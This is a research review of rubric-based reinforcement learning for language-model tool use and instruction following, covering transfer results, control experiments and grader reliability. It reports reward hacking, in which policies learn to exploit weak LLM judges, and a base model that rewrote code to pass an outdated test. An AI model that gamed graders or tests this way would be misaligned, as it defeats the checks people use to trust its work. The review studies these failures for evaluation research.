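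Qwen3.5-122B-A10B was trained on 363 tasks from 27 categories, including spreadsheets, calendars, web browsing and command-line work. A successful attempt typically takes 30 to 40 rounds of tool calls. Python programs check each criterion against the final state of the files and applications, so a persuasive final message doesn't raise the score. On 40 held-out tasks, the pass rate rose from 10.0% (four tasks) to 27.5% (eleven tasks).

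| Outside test | Before | After | Change in points | What it shares with the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | 22.2% | 31.8% | +9.6 | Some of the same tool servers and tool definitions |
| τ²-Bench, four domains | 54.8% | 60.1% | +5.3 | Similar capabilities and possibly some similar tools |
| BFCL-V4 | 55.7% | 59.2% | +3.5 | Similar capabilities and possibly some similar tools |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% | +5.8 | No software-engineering tasks |
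| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% | +2.8 | Command-line work, but no software-engineering tasks |

Toolathlon shows the largest gain of the five benchmarks but is the least independent. It inspired the training collection, which reused some of the benchmark's servers. Its scores also influenced the choice of base model and of the model that supplied worked examples. In an earlier post, Surge AI called Toolathlon disjoint from the training set. The paper supports this claim for the tasks and graders but not for the tools.

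SWE-Bench Pro is a stronger test because its tasks involve fixing problems in existing software projects, which is very different from the simulated workplace tasks. It is also larger, with 731 tasks, and the gain is 2.6 times its standard error of about 2.2 points. This is firmer evidence of transfer than either run's Toolathlon score. But the training included terminals, so part of the gain could come from practice with the commands that programmers use to search and edit files.

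The BFCL-V4 result suggests that the training helped most on longer tasks. Scores rose by about 5 points each on the agentic and multi-turn sections but fell slightly on Non-Live and Hallucination.

Mehta and colleagues first trained the base model to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by Kimi K2.6, a different open-weight model, because the base model solved too few of the training tasks to start with reinforcement learning. The gains result from both stages together, and some of the transfer may come from copying Kimi's working methods. Surge AI's earlier post suggests that reinforcement learning also contributed. After imitation alone, the model often read the right files but never wrote the required output, whereas after both stages it wrote the file and checked it. The post gives examples but no counts.

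**Reward for effort.** The paper adds an important detail about partial credit and the rise from 16.8% to 82.7% in the share of training tasks that earned any reward. If a rollout met fewer than half of the criteria, it could still earn a minimum reward for effort. With *g* as the share of criteria met and *n* as the number of tool calls, the reward for such a rollout was

$$r = \max(g, e), \qquad e = 0.05\min(n, 6) + 0.05\,a + 0.05\,b$$

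where *a* is 1 if the rollout ended normally and *b* is 1 if it used more than three different tools. Both are otherwise 0.

A rollout that made six calls with four tools and ended normally therefore earned 0.40 whether it met none of ten criteria or four, so training couldn't favour the better one. The 82.7% also includes tasks whose only reward was for effort, so the benefit of partial credit alone is at most that large. The paper doesn't separate the effect of partial credit from that of the effort reward.

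The effort reward also makes it harder to tell whether the model became more skilled or only more thorough, because it directly encouraged the model to use tools and finish tasks. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may have contributed to the gain on Toolathlon's office tasks, where the base model had scored zero, but they didn't train a version without it.

### Signs of better constraint tracking in office work and code

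Mehta and colleagues compared attempts at the same tasks before and after training, and some of the changes go beyond increased effort. One held-out task was to plan a student's courses using only second-year courses. The base model identified this rule and flagged STAT1010 as a first-year course, but chose it anyway when it had to fix a semester with too many credits. The trained model chose a valid course and moved another one to reduce the load.

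The base model made a similar mistake on a SWE-Bench Pro programming task. The task required a program to preserve certain control characters, and the model's first version did so. The model then changed its code to pass an old test that checked for the previous behaviour, and the program no longer met the requirement. The trained model identified the test as out of date.

In both cases, the base model had recognized the requirement but lost track of it while fixing something else. Surge AI claims that this kind of constraint tracking is general, and the two examples are more persuasive evidence than a model following a formatting rule throughout a conversation. But the analysis focused on tasks that the base model failed and the trained model passed, so it doesn't show how often the trained model makes the same mistake, or how often training introduced it on tasks that the base model had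 solved.

Counts across all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks avoid that selection. The share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, though the reward contained no term for running tests. The model inspected files about as often as before, but the share of retrieved text that it had already seen fell from 22.5% to 14.3%. The average number of lines it added to the code fell from 416 to 112.

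More effort alone doesn't explain that pattern, because the model repeated less and wrote less. But it did check more, and telling the base model to run the tests might have had a similar effect. Kimi's worked examples may also have taught the habit of checking. Surge AI describes its account of better goals and closer checking as an interpretation of the model's behaviour, not a finding about its internal workings.

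The reward on the training tasks fell in the second epoch, and performance was worse still by the third. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted, or fit the training tasks too closely. But an overfitted model would normally keep doing well on its training tasks, so the falling reward may point to unstable training instead. The reported transfer comes from a model that saw each task once in reinforcement learning.

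### Scale AI's run on MCP Atlas

Scale AI has also tested rubric rewards on tool use. Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 tasks, each with its own rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the rollouts, and the reward was the share of essential criteria met. They then tested the model on MCP Atlas, Scale AI's benchmark of tasks that combine several tools.

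| Measure on MCP Atlas | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (average share of the rubric) | 23.5% | 30.4% | +6.9 |
| Tasks with a score of at least 0.50 | 15.8% | 31.9% | +16.1 |
| Tasks with a score of at least 0.75 | 7.7% | 17.3% | +9.6 |

Dumitru and colleagues emphasise that the pass rates more than doubled. A pass mark can magnify a modest change, because a response that improves from 0.45 to 0.55 counts as a new pass. Coverage, the more cautious measure, rose by 6.9 points. Still, MCP Atlas has about 1,000 tasks according to Li and colleagues, so a gain of this size is unlikely to be noise.

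The greater difficulty is that the training closely resembles the test, and Scale AI built both the training data and MCP Atlas. Dumitru and colleagues describe the training data as aligned with the task, and credit its range of tools for the improvement across MCP Atlas. They describe both collections as including customer databases, calendars and email. Both also score a model against rubrics for individual tasks, and Li and colleagues list MCP Atlas among the benchmarks that don't check results by execution. Dumitru and colleagues don't say in their post whether the two share any servers, or how Scale AI kept the tasks separate.

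MCP Atlas is therefore closer to a held-out split than to an independent benchmark here. The result shows that rubric rewards can improve tool use on similar tasks, but it adds little evidence of transfer to dissimilar ones. Dumitru and colleagues call the experiment controlled, yet they report only one model before and after training. Adding an outside test such as Toolathlon, or a second copy of the model trained on the same tasks with a different reward, would have been more informative.

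One useful difference from CoreCraft's rewards was that Scale AI's judge was given the tool calls as well as the results, so the rubric could give credit for individual steps. In a sample rollout, the model had to find the billing ticket that was resolved earliest, then look up when the person who wrote its first comment had last logged in. The model read the comments and looked up the commenter correctly, but for ticket 46 instead of ticket 48. Credit for sound steps could teach the model a method that works on other tasks, or it could reward the model for carrying out those steps on the wrong ticket.

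After training, the model repeated fewer tool calls and more often used the right parameters the first time. It also ended most attempts itself, whereas the base model had often reached the step limit without calling the tool that ends a task. Surge AI's office training run, which directly rewarded normal endings, produced a similar change.

Finishing tasks properly would help a model on almost any agent benchmark, so it could raise scores on several tests at once without any improvement in planning or constraint tracking. Comparing only the tasks that both versions of a model finished would help to separate the effect of finishing from better planning or constraint tracking, but neither company reports such a comparison.

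## Experiments that vary the training constraints, rewards or environments

Most of the results so far compare a model before and after training. The difference in scores can also reflect factors other than the rubrics, such as practice on the prompts, a change in answer length and luck. A control arm, a comparison run that differs only in the factor under test, isolates that factor's effect. For example, if rubric training raises a score from 40% to 50%, and a second copy of the model trained on the same prompts with a cruder reward reaches 47%, then only three of the ten points depend on the rubrics.

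A three-point difference could still be luck, because training the same model twice gives different results. In *RISED*, Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B several times with plain GRPO on three kinds of task. The model's final pass rate on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, averaged 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points between runs. The five other methods they tried had standard deviations of 0.8 to 6.9 points on the same test. Most of the experiments below report one score per arm and don't estimate the variation between runs, so small differences between arms mean little.

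### What random rewards can do

Research on mathematics shows that before-and-after scores can be very misleading. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards, some of which carried no information about whether an answer was right. They tested the copies on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 in points |
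|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards at random) | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | +13.8 |

Random rewards shouldn't favour any response on average. The researchers traced the effect to GRPO's cap on changes in a token's probability. With a typical cap of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1, but it can reach the lower limit of 0.72. The cap therefore limits decreases in the token's probability but not increases, so the model does more of what it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math already tended to reason by writing code, which suited these problems. The share of its answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this tendency.

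*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Mingqi Wu, Zhihao Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies another likely cause. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word more than half the time, which suggests that it had seen the problems in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it can't have seen, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement.

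Neither study used rubrics, so their results apply to rubric training only by analogy. But the small model in the ComplexConstraints run also belongs to the Qwen family, and it too may have had useful habits, such as rereading the prompt, that almost any reward would have reinforced. Training a copy on the same 900 prompts with random rewards would measure this effect, and it would be inexpensive because it needs no judge.

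### Rules the model did not practise

IFEval, the benchmark of formatting rules from the RIFL and *Autorubric* runs, uses 25 types of constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new types and 300 prompts. Leading models at the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench, while many models, some with just 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval. The researchers conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints. But they also chose challenging constraints for IFBench, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, so harder rules may explain part of the gap.

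Their training experiments are better evidence because they control what the model practised. The experiments added constraints to ordinary requests, and a program rewarded the model for each constraint it met. The constraints came from IFEval and from IFTrain, a set of 29 new types, none of which appears in IFBench. Each prompt therefore had something like a short rubric, but a program checked the answers instead of a judge model, so learning to please a judge can't explain the gains. The main model was Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

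| Test | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraint types in the training) | 81.1% | 92.2% | 59% |
| IFBench (new constraint types) | 25.5% | 44.6% | 26% |

Training on some rules clearly helped with others, but less than half as much as it helped with the trained rules, measured by failures removed. IFBench's harder rules may again explain part of the difference. The new rules were also partly familiar, because the researchers designed IFTrain to teach operations such as copying, counting and formatting, which IFBench tests in other combinations.

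One experiment kept the constraint types the same between training and testing but changed the numbers in them. For example, one copy of the model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than a second copy trained on the test values. A third copy, trained on a wider range that included the test values, matched or outperformed the second. Some of what the model learned was evidently tied to particular numbers, though writing an answer in five sentences is also a different task from writing one in thirty-five.

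The researchers also left out one category of constraint at a time during training. Leaving out length or keyword rules lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out capitalisation or format rules barely changed it. The untrained model already followed 94.2% of the format rules but only 68.6% of the length rules, so it had much less to learn about format. Practice with other constraints could also have taught the model capitalisation and formatting.

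**Constraints per prompt.** Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. This is what we would expect from Surge AI's argument for dense prompts. But a prompt with six constraints also gives more practice than a prompt with one, as the sequences did in He and colleagues' experiment. Separating the effect of density from the effect of practice would require another training run with more prompts and fewer constraints in each.

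To test transfer between formats, Pyatkin and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on single prompts, short conversations or both. In the conversations, the model had already answered a request, and the user then asked it to rewrite the answer to meet a constraint.

| Training data | IFEval, single prompt | IFEval, conversation | IFBench, single prompt | IFBench, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
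| Single prompts | 89.1% | 85.2% | 45.9% | 71.7% |
| Conversations | 81.5% | 90.2% | 34.7% | 68.6% |
| Both | 86.6% | 89.5% | 54.8% | 72.9% |

With new constraint types in conversations, the copy trained on single prompts did about as well as the copy trained on conversations. This supports the hypothesis that the skill carries over from prompts to conversations. It did not carry over in the other direction, since training on conversations gave a much lower IFBench score on single prompts. These conversations are easier than those in MultiChallenge in one respect, because the constraint comes in the last message and the model doesn't have to remember a rule from several turns ago.

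Reasoning at length may also help with unfamiliar rules. A base version of Llama 3.1, trained with a prompt that encouraged it to reason first, scored 54.1% on IFBench, about ten points above the trained Tülu model, which builds on the same base. It scored four points below Tülu on IFEval. Tülu had also been through earlier training, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning matters more when the model has no learned habit for a rule.

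The same contrast between familiar and new rules appears when training methods are compared. Pyatkin and colleagues trained copies of Tülu on the same prompts and constraints with GRPO and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. GRPO finished 10.0 points ahead on IFEval but only 1.3 ahead on IFBench. The standard error of a difference between two IFBench scores is about 3.7 points. Judging by IFEval alone would therefore greatly overestimate what GRPO adds for rules the model hasn't practised.

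### When following the rules costs quality

The trained Tülu model became worse at answering people's requests. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses to everyday requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points. In an extreme example, a prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required certain keywords, at least 972 words and six highlighted sections. The model repeated the highlighted keywords over and over, and never mentioned the flowers or the price.

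Pyatkin and colleagues tried to reverse the drop in AlpacaEval score by adding a reward model that rates how well a response answers the request. If a response met any constraints, it earned an extra point for a high rating and lost half a point for a low one. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, but IFBench fell to 30%. That fall erased about three quarters of the gain on new constraint types, though the researchers describe the instruction-following score as slightly lower. Shorter training may explain part of the loss, since this run had 1,100 steps and a typical run had 2,000.

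Part of a gain on unseen constraints can therefore come from a general tendency to put constraints ahead of the request. A rubric can partly guard against this by including criteria about the substance of the answer. The flower-shop response, for example, would have failed any criterion that required the right price.

### Transfer between simple rules and matters of judgement

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used rewards closer to a rubric. Its training set had 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints each. A program checked rules about length, keywords and format, while a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judged requirements about content and style. A response earned 0.5 for meeting all the program-checked rules and another 0.5 for meeting all the judged requirements, so its reward was 0, 0.5 or 1.

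They started from an earlier checkpoint of Tülu 3 and trained further copies with parts of the reward removed:

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4% | 40.3% | 63% |
| Program for simple rules, judge for content and style | 84.5% | 54.0% | 72% |
| Judge for everything | 81.7% | 51.2% | 70% |
| Judge for content and style only | 76.2% | 52.0% | 73% |
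| Program for simple rules only | 74.7% | 46.0% | 59% |

The fourth row is among the best evidence for a general skill in these studies. IFEval tests only rules that a program can check. A copy of the model that was rewarded only for content and style, not for following such rules, still improved on IFEval by 7.8 points. That is nearly three standard errors with IFEval's 541 prompts, and at least as large as the gain from rewarding the simple rules alone. Because a program checks the answers, the improvement can't come from pleasing a judge.

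There was no such transfer in the other direction. Rewarding only simple rules left the model four points below its starting score on CFBench, which covers many kinds of constraint. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that training on formatting rules barely changed scores in law and moral reasoning. Both results fit Surge AI's view that simple rules teach reflexes while richer requirements teach something broader. The comparison between the two copies of the model isn't perfectly balanced, though, because about 78% of the constraints in the training set concerned content or style, which gave the copy rewarded for these more to learn from.

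The CFBench result also helps address the problem of random rewards. Both copies of the model were trained on the same prompts with the same algorithm, but one gained ten points and the other lost four. An effect that reinforcement learning on these prompts has regardless of the reward can't explain this difference.

The full method improved performance on most types of constraint in IFEval, including types absent from the training set, though the gains were larger for types in the training set. One exception was the requirement to start or end a response in a particular way. This constraint is very simple, so a general skill at following instructions should have improved performance on it too.

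Peng and colleagues trained their model only on single-turn English prompts, but it also gained 13.7 points on the third turn of multilingual conversations and 21.5 points on SysBench, which tests how well models follow system prompts. The ComplexConstraints and RIFL models made their largest AdvancedIF gains on system prompts. None of the three papers explains why this skill improved so much. Perhaps the models could already follow system prompts before this training but gave them too little weight.

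Other results in the study support elicitation more directly. Before training, the two models that Peng and colleagues used scored over 20 points higher on IFEval with 64 attempts at each prompt than with one. Training raised the Tülu model's one-attempt score by 16.1 points, which left it below what the untrained model had reached with 64 attempts. Some of the successes in 64 attempts will have been accidental, since a response can have the right number of words by chance.

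Unlike the model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained, this model improved on AlpacaEval 2, from 7.9 to 22.0. Rewards for content may have prevented the loss of quality, but the model also started from a less polished version of Tülu and had more room to improve. A second model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed on the same test.

### Checklists, strict marking and marks for individual words

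Vijay Viswanathan, Yanchao Sun and colleagues compared explicit criteria with a reward model's single score in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025). They had a language model turn each instruction into a checklist, used judges and programs to score responses against it, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer higher-scoring responses. They trained other copies with existing reward models. Only the checklist copy improved on all five benchmarks in the study, gaining 4 points on FollowBench, 6 on InFoBench and 3 on Arena-Hard. The gains are modest and language models judged the responses, but the comparison suggests that criteria written for each prompt are more useful than one general rating.

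Experts may not need to write the criteria. In the HealthBench comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, policies trained with physicians' rubrics did no better than policies trained with rubrics a model wrote from reference answers. *RubricBench* (2026) found a gap of roughly 27 points between judging with human-written rubrics and judging with model-written ones, but that gap measures how accurately a judge assesses responses. It doesn't directly measure how well a policy trained with either kind of rubric would do on new tasks.

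In the RIFL run, rewarding a response only if it met every criterion worked better than rewarding it for the share of criteria it met. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) repeats this comparison with three smaller models, using programs to check simple rules and DeepSeek-V3 to judge the rest. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, in the share of prompts for which the response met every constraint.

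| Model | Reward | MulDimIF | IFBench | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Share of criteria | +18.3 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | All or nothing | +18.2 | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Share of criteria | +15.6 | +2.4 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | All or nothing | +18.3 | +6.1 | +2.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Share of criteria | +21.5 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | All or nothing | +31.4 | +2.4 | +2.0 |

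With IFEval included, the strict reward did better in nine of twelve comparisons, often by very little. The largest difference was on the Llama model and came from an unstable partial-credit run, in which accuracy on the training prompts dropped sharply partway through. Before training, all three models passed at least 35% of the MulDimIF tasks, with Llama the lowest at 35%, so these results don't settle which reward is better for prompts as dense as those in ComplexConstraints.

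Every model improved by at least 15 points on MulDimIF, which supplied some of the training prompts, but none improved by more than three on AdvancedIF, which Meta and Surge AI built separately. *Rubrics to Tokens* classes both tests as in-domain, but most of the improvement evidently depended on the source of the prompts. The ComplexConstraints run raised the AdvancedIF score of another version of Qwen3-4B by 8.4 points. Skills learned from its dense, expert-written prompts may transfer better, but that version also reasons before answering and started from a much lower score, which could also explain the larger gain.

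The main proposal in *Rubrics to Tokens* is a way to restore the detail that GRPO discards when it reduces a rubric to one number. A second model predicts which tokens made the response meet or miss each criterion. If a rubric forbids the word "ride" and the response uses it, most of the blame falls on that word. The advantage for token *t* in response *i* then has two parts:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \hat{A}^{\text{response}}_{i} + 0.5\,\hat{A}^{\text{token}}_{i,t}$$

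This comes closer than plain GRPO to the separate training of each competency that Mehta and colleagues describe. Compared with the strongest ordinary rewards, it raised the share of fully solved prompts by an average of 2.5 points. As a control, the study also trained a copy of Qwen3-4B with random token weights. That copy scored 70.4% on IFEval, compared with 83.0% for equal weights and 85.2% for predicted weights, so the benefit depends on crediting the right words. On AdvancedIF, however, adding the predicted weights to the all-or-nothing reward raised the score by only 0.2 points.

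Training with this method changed GPQA scores by at most 0.5 points on each of the three models. The runs in science and medicine that improved GPQA had trained on related questions. Training only on instruction following apparently doesn't improve science answers, so those earlier gains more likely came from better recall of the subject.

### Grouping criteria by ability

If rubric training teaches general abilities, organising the training around them might help. In *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a model to sort the criteria for 2,460 science questions into six abilities, such as explaining causes, designing experiments and assessing evidence. During training, their method estimates which ability is weakest for each question, samples some responses with hints about it, and gives extra credit to responses that do better on that ability. The method leaves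 the hints out of the prompt when it updates the policy, so the policy has to learn to do without them.

Copies of Qwen3-4B were trained in several ways from the same starting point, using questions from RubricHub. ResearchQA and SQAv2 are separate sets of research questions that call for written answers.

| Training | RubricHub, held-out | ResearchQA | SQAv2 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
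| None | 50.8 | 64.5 | 81.4 | 42.8 |
| Imitating 606 good answers | 50.6 | 69.4 | 83.2 | 44.1 |
| GRPO without rubrics | 52.4 | 64.3 | 83.1 | 43.8 |
| GRPO with rubrics | 54.9 | 69.4 | 84.0 | 45.2 |
| Rubrics grouped by ability | 55.0 | 71.9 | 85.8 | 47.6 |

Ordinary rubric rewards did better than GRPO without rubrics on all four tests. Huang and colleagues don't explain what they rewarded in the run without rubrics, so it's hard to know what this advantage reflects. Imitation gave no improvement on RubricHub but matched rubric rewards exactly on ResearchQA, so at least some of the transfer to ResearchQA doesn't require rubric rewards or any other reinforcement learning.

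Grouping the criteria made almost no difference on RubricHub but added about two points on each of the other tests. A method that teaches general abilities should produce this pattern, with most of its benefit outside the training source. However, the evidence is weak because each method had only one training run, and the new method also generated 12,800 extra responses to diagnose weaknesses. On GPQA Diamond, even the new method's whole gain of 4.8 points is slightly less than one standard error.

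In an ablation on 128 questions, the full method scored 55.4, and ordinary rubric training, which has neither the hints nor the extra credit, scored 54.3. The full method scored 48.4 without the hints and 48.5 without the extra credit. If each part helped by itself, the versions with only one part should have beaten ordinary rubric training. Either the two parts help only when combined, or results vary between runs by more than the improvement that Huang and colleagues claim.

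### Fewer environments with better checks

Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer from CoreCraft to the quality, diversity and realism of the environment. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue that the quality of the checks matters more than the number or diversity of environments. They worked with agents that carry out tasks through the command line, and began with TMax, an existing collection of synthetic environments.

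In Yao and colleagues' method, RIVER, a model applies rubrics to the environments rather than to the policy's responses. It looks for eight kinds of defect, such as a test that accepts wrong solutions or a check that doesn't match the instructions, and it found at least one in more than 60% of the environments. The researchers removed those environments, along with tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, which left about 3,500. The policy then earned a reward only if it passed every test, with a small penalty subtracted for repeating itself without gaining new information.

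Reinforcement learning on fewer than 30% of the original environments produced larger gains than training on the full collection, by an average of 106% on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% on Terminal-Bench v2.1, across models from 2 to 27 billion parameters. (A gain 30% larger would be 6.5 points instead of 5, for example.) This is good evidence that more environments aren't always better. The improvement came from a combination of accurate checks, the removal of tasks that were too hard and the penalty for repetition, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the checks. The policy's reward didn't come from a rubric, so the result applies to rubric training by analogy. Models trained on criteria that pass bad work probably learn habits that fail elsewhere.

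Yao and colleagues explain transfer much as the research on combining skills does. On their account, a model learns commands and facts before reinforcement learning, which then teaches it when to explore, check its work or abandon a failing approach. They tested how well different features of an attempt predict its success, measured as the chance that a prediction ranks a random successful attempt above a random failed one (0.5 for guessing). Patterns of behaviour across many steps scored 0.74, up from 0.64 before reinforcement learning, while the presence of particular skills scored about 0.55.

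These figures fit the claim about workflow decomposition, but they don't show what causes success, because an agent is more likely to get as far as verifying its results when the work is already going well.

### Which environments benefit from each other

Wang and colleagues also use rubrics without turning them into rewards. A judge labels each rollout using a list of 82 behaviours, such as revising a plan after a failure or repeating a failed action, which are grouped into 11 broader skills. The reward comes from the environments' own checks.

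One experiment trained a model only on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and tested it throughout training in three other environments: database queries, household tasks and everyday applications. The aim was to see whether the model improved most where it behaved much as it did in the shop. Across the three test environments, the correlation between similarity and improvement was 0.60. It fell to 0.43 when the comparison used only 11 broad skills, which can miss differences between environments. For instance, the shop and the database both involve using tools and formatting calls correctly, but they require different specific behaviours.

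If this holds more widely, it counts against a very broad reading of Surge AI's claim. Transfer would depend on specific habits that two environments share, and a general label such as "workflow decomposition" would be a poor way to predict where gains will appear. But the correlation comes from 19 checkpoints of one training run in three environments, and checkpoints of the same run resemble each other. When the researchers counted only desirable behaviours, the correlation was −0.52. Performance therefore tended to improve less in environments that shared more of these behaviours with the shop, which is hard to reconcile with any simple account of transfer.

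The full method uses the labels to choose which rollouts to train on and to give extra guidance about good behaviour. This guidance matters because GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts with identical rewards, and 62.9% of the groups in one run were like this. The method's average pass rate across three environments was 5.8 points higher than plain GRPO's on Qwen2.5-3B and 6.9 points higher on Qwen3-4B. When plain GRPO was given twice as many rollouts per update, the method still scored 2.7 points higher on the first model and 0.6 points higher on the second. The tests used held-out tasks from the training environments, so these gains are evidence of more efficient learning, not of transfer to a new environment. When Wang and colleagues added everyday applications as a fourth environment, they trained on it too. Their method began to make progress there, while plain GRPO stayed near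 zero.

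## Tests of whether the model learned the task or the grader

A controlled comparison can show that rubric rewards raised a score. But if a language model supplied both the rewards and the score, the trained model may only have learned to produce responses that suit that kind of judge. Researchers have tested for this by regrading the same responses with stronger judges and with judges that never see the rubric. They have also trained models with a judge whose bias they chose, then graded the responses again.

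In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that random grading errors mostly slow learning. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are worse, sometimes even when they are rare at first, because training makes the trigger more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its reward this way without doing better work.

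### The exploitation rate

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. They ran each training twice, changing only the judge that supplied the reward. A panel of stronger judges from three different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded responses throughout training but never supplied any reward. The weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with it on 92% in both.

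Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only what the policy has just learned. Every 25 training steps, the researchers found the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

*w* is a criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the training judge newly credits the criterion, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. The sums cover every criterion for 300 test prompts.

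Suppose a question about treating a burn has ten criteria of equal weight. The training judge credited four of them at the last check and now credits seven, including five it didn't credit before. The panel accepts two of those five, splits on one and unanimously rejects two. The exploitation rate is 2/5, or 40%. The measure is conservative because the split verdict doesn't count as exploitation.

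| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate in medicine could have risen without exploitation speeding up. Suppose 100 criteria become newly credited early in training, 39 of them wrongly. If wrong credits continue at the same pace while genuine ones fall from 61 to 21, because the model has already learned most of what it can, the share of new credits that are wrong rises from 39% to 65% (39/60).

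The panel's scores measure more directly how much of the improvement was real. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250, then fell to 36.0% by step 450 while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. Training with even a weak judge therefore improved the model, but most of the benefit came early. The self-internalization gap, a signal from the policy's own probabilities that the next section explains, suggested a similar stopping time.

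HealthBench scores, which came from yet another judge, followed the same pattern. In training with the weak judge, they rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%. With the strong judge, they ended at 31.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the late loss was 25% of the earlier gain, but their published scores give 19%. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate under the weak judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

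The judges' errors fell into three groups. In 36% of them, a criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the response met only some. In 35%, the judge credited a point that the response only implied or left unsupported. In 29%, it accepted a statement on the right topic in place of the specific claim the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

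Surge AI's rubrics may be prone to the errors judges make on criteria with several parts. Mehta and colleagues advise against splitting criteria as finely as possible, because very small criteria can reward wrong answers that superficially resemble the right one. They aim for the smallest meaningful unit instead. That may be sensible, but a criterion with more parts gives a judge more chances to overlook one. Mehta and colleagues also write the correct answer into factual criteria, which reduces the risk that a judge will accept an answer that covers the right topic but doesn't make the right claim.

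Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of responses. Each panel member scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, which gives passes and failures equal weight and equals 100 when agreement is perfect. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, as high as the panel, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct. Requiring all three panel judges to agree didn't raise the score. Combining judges usually helps when their errors are independent, but Gupta and Joshi report that language model judges tend to make the same mistakes.

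### When the rubric itself leaves something out

A policy can also meet the criteria it is rewarded for and still produce worse responses because the rubric omits something that matters, and a better judge can't fix that omission.

To test for it, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared its responses with the base model's on 500 prompts. When the three panel judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three judges compared responses without a rubric, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. The judges without a rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

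| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics may explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% rewarded avoiding something or getting every fact right. Listing what a medical answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest increase for safety disclaimers. The share it met of the criteria about avoiding errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its responses also nearly tripled in length.

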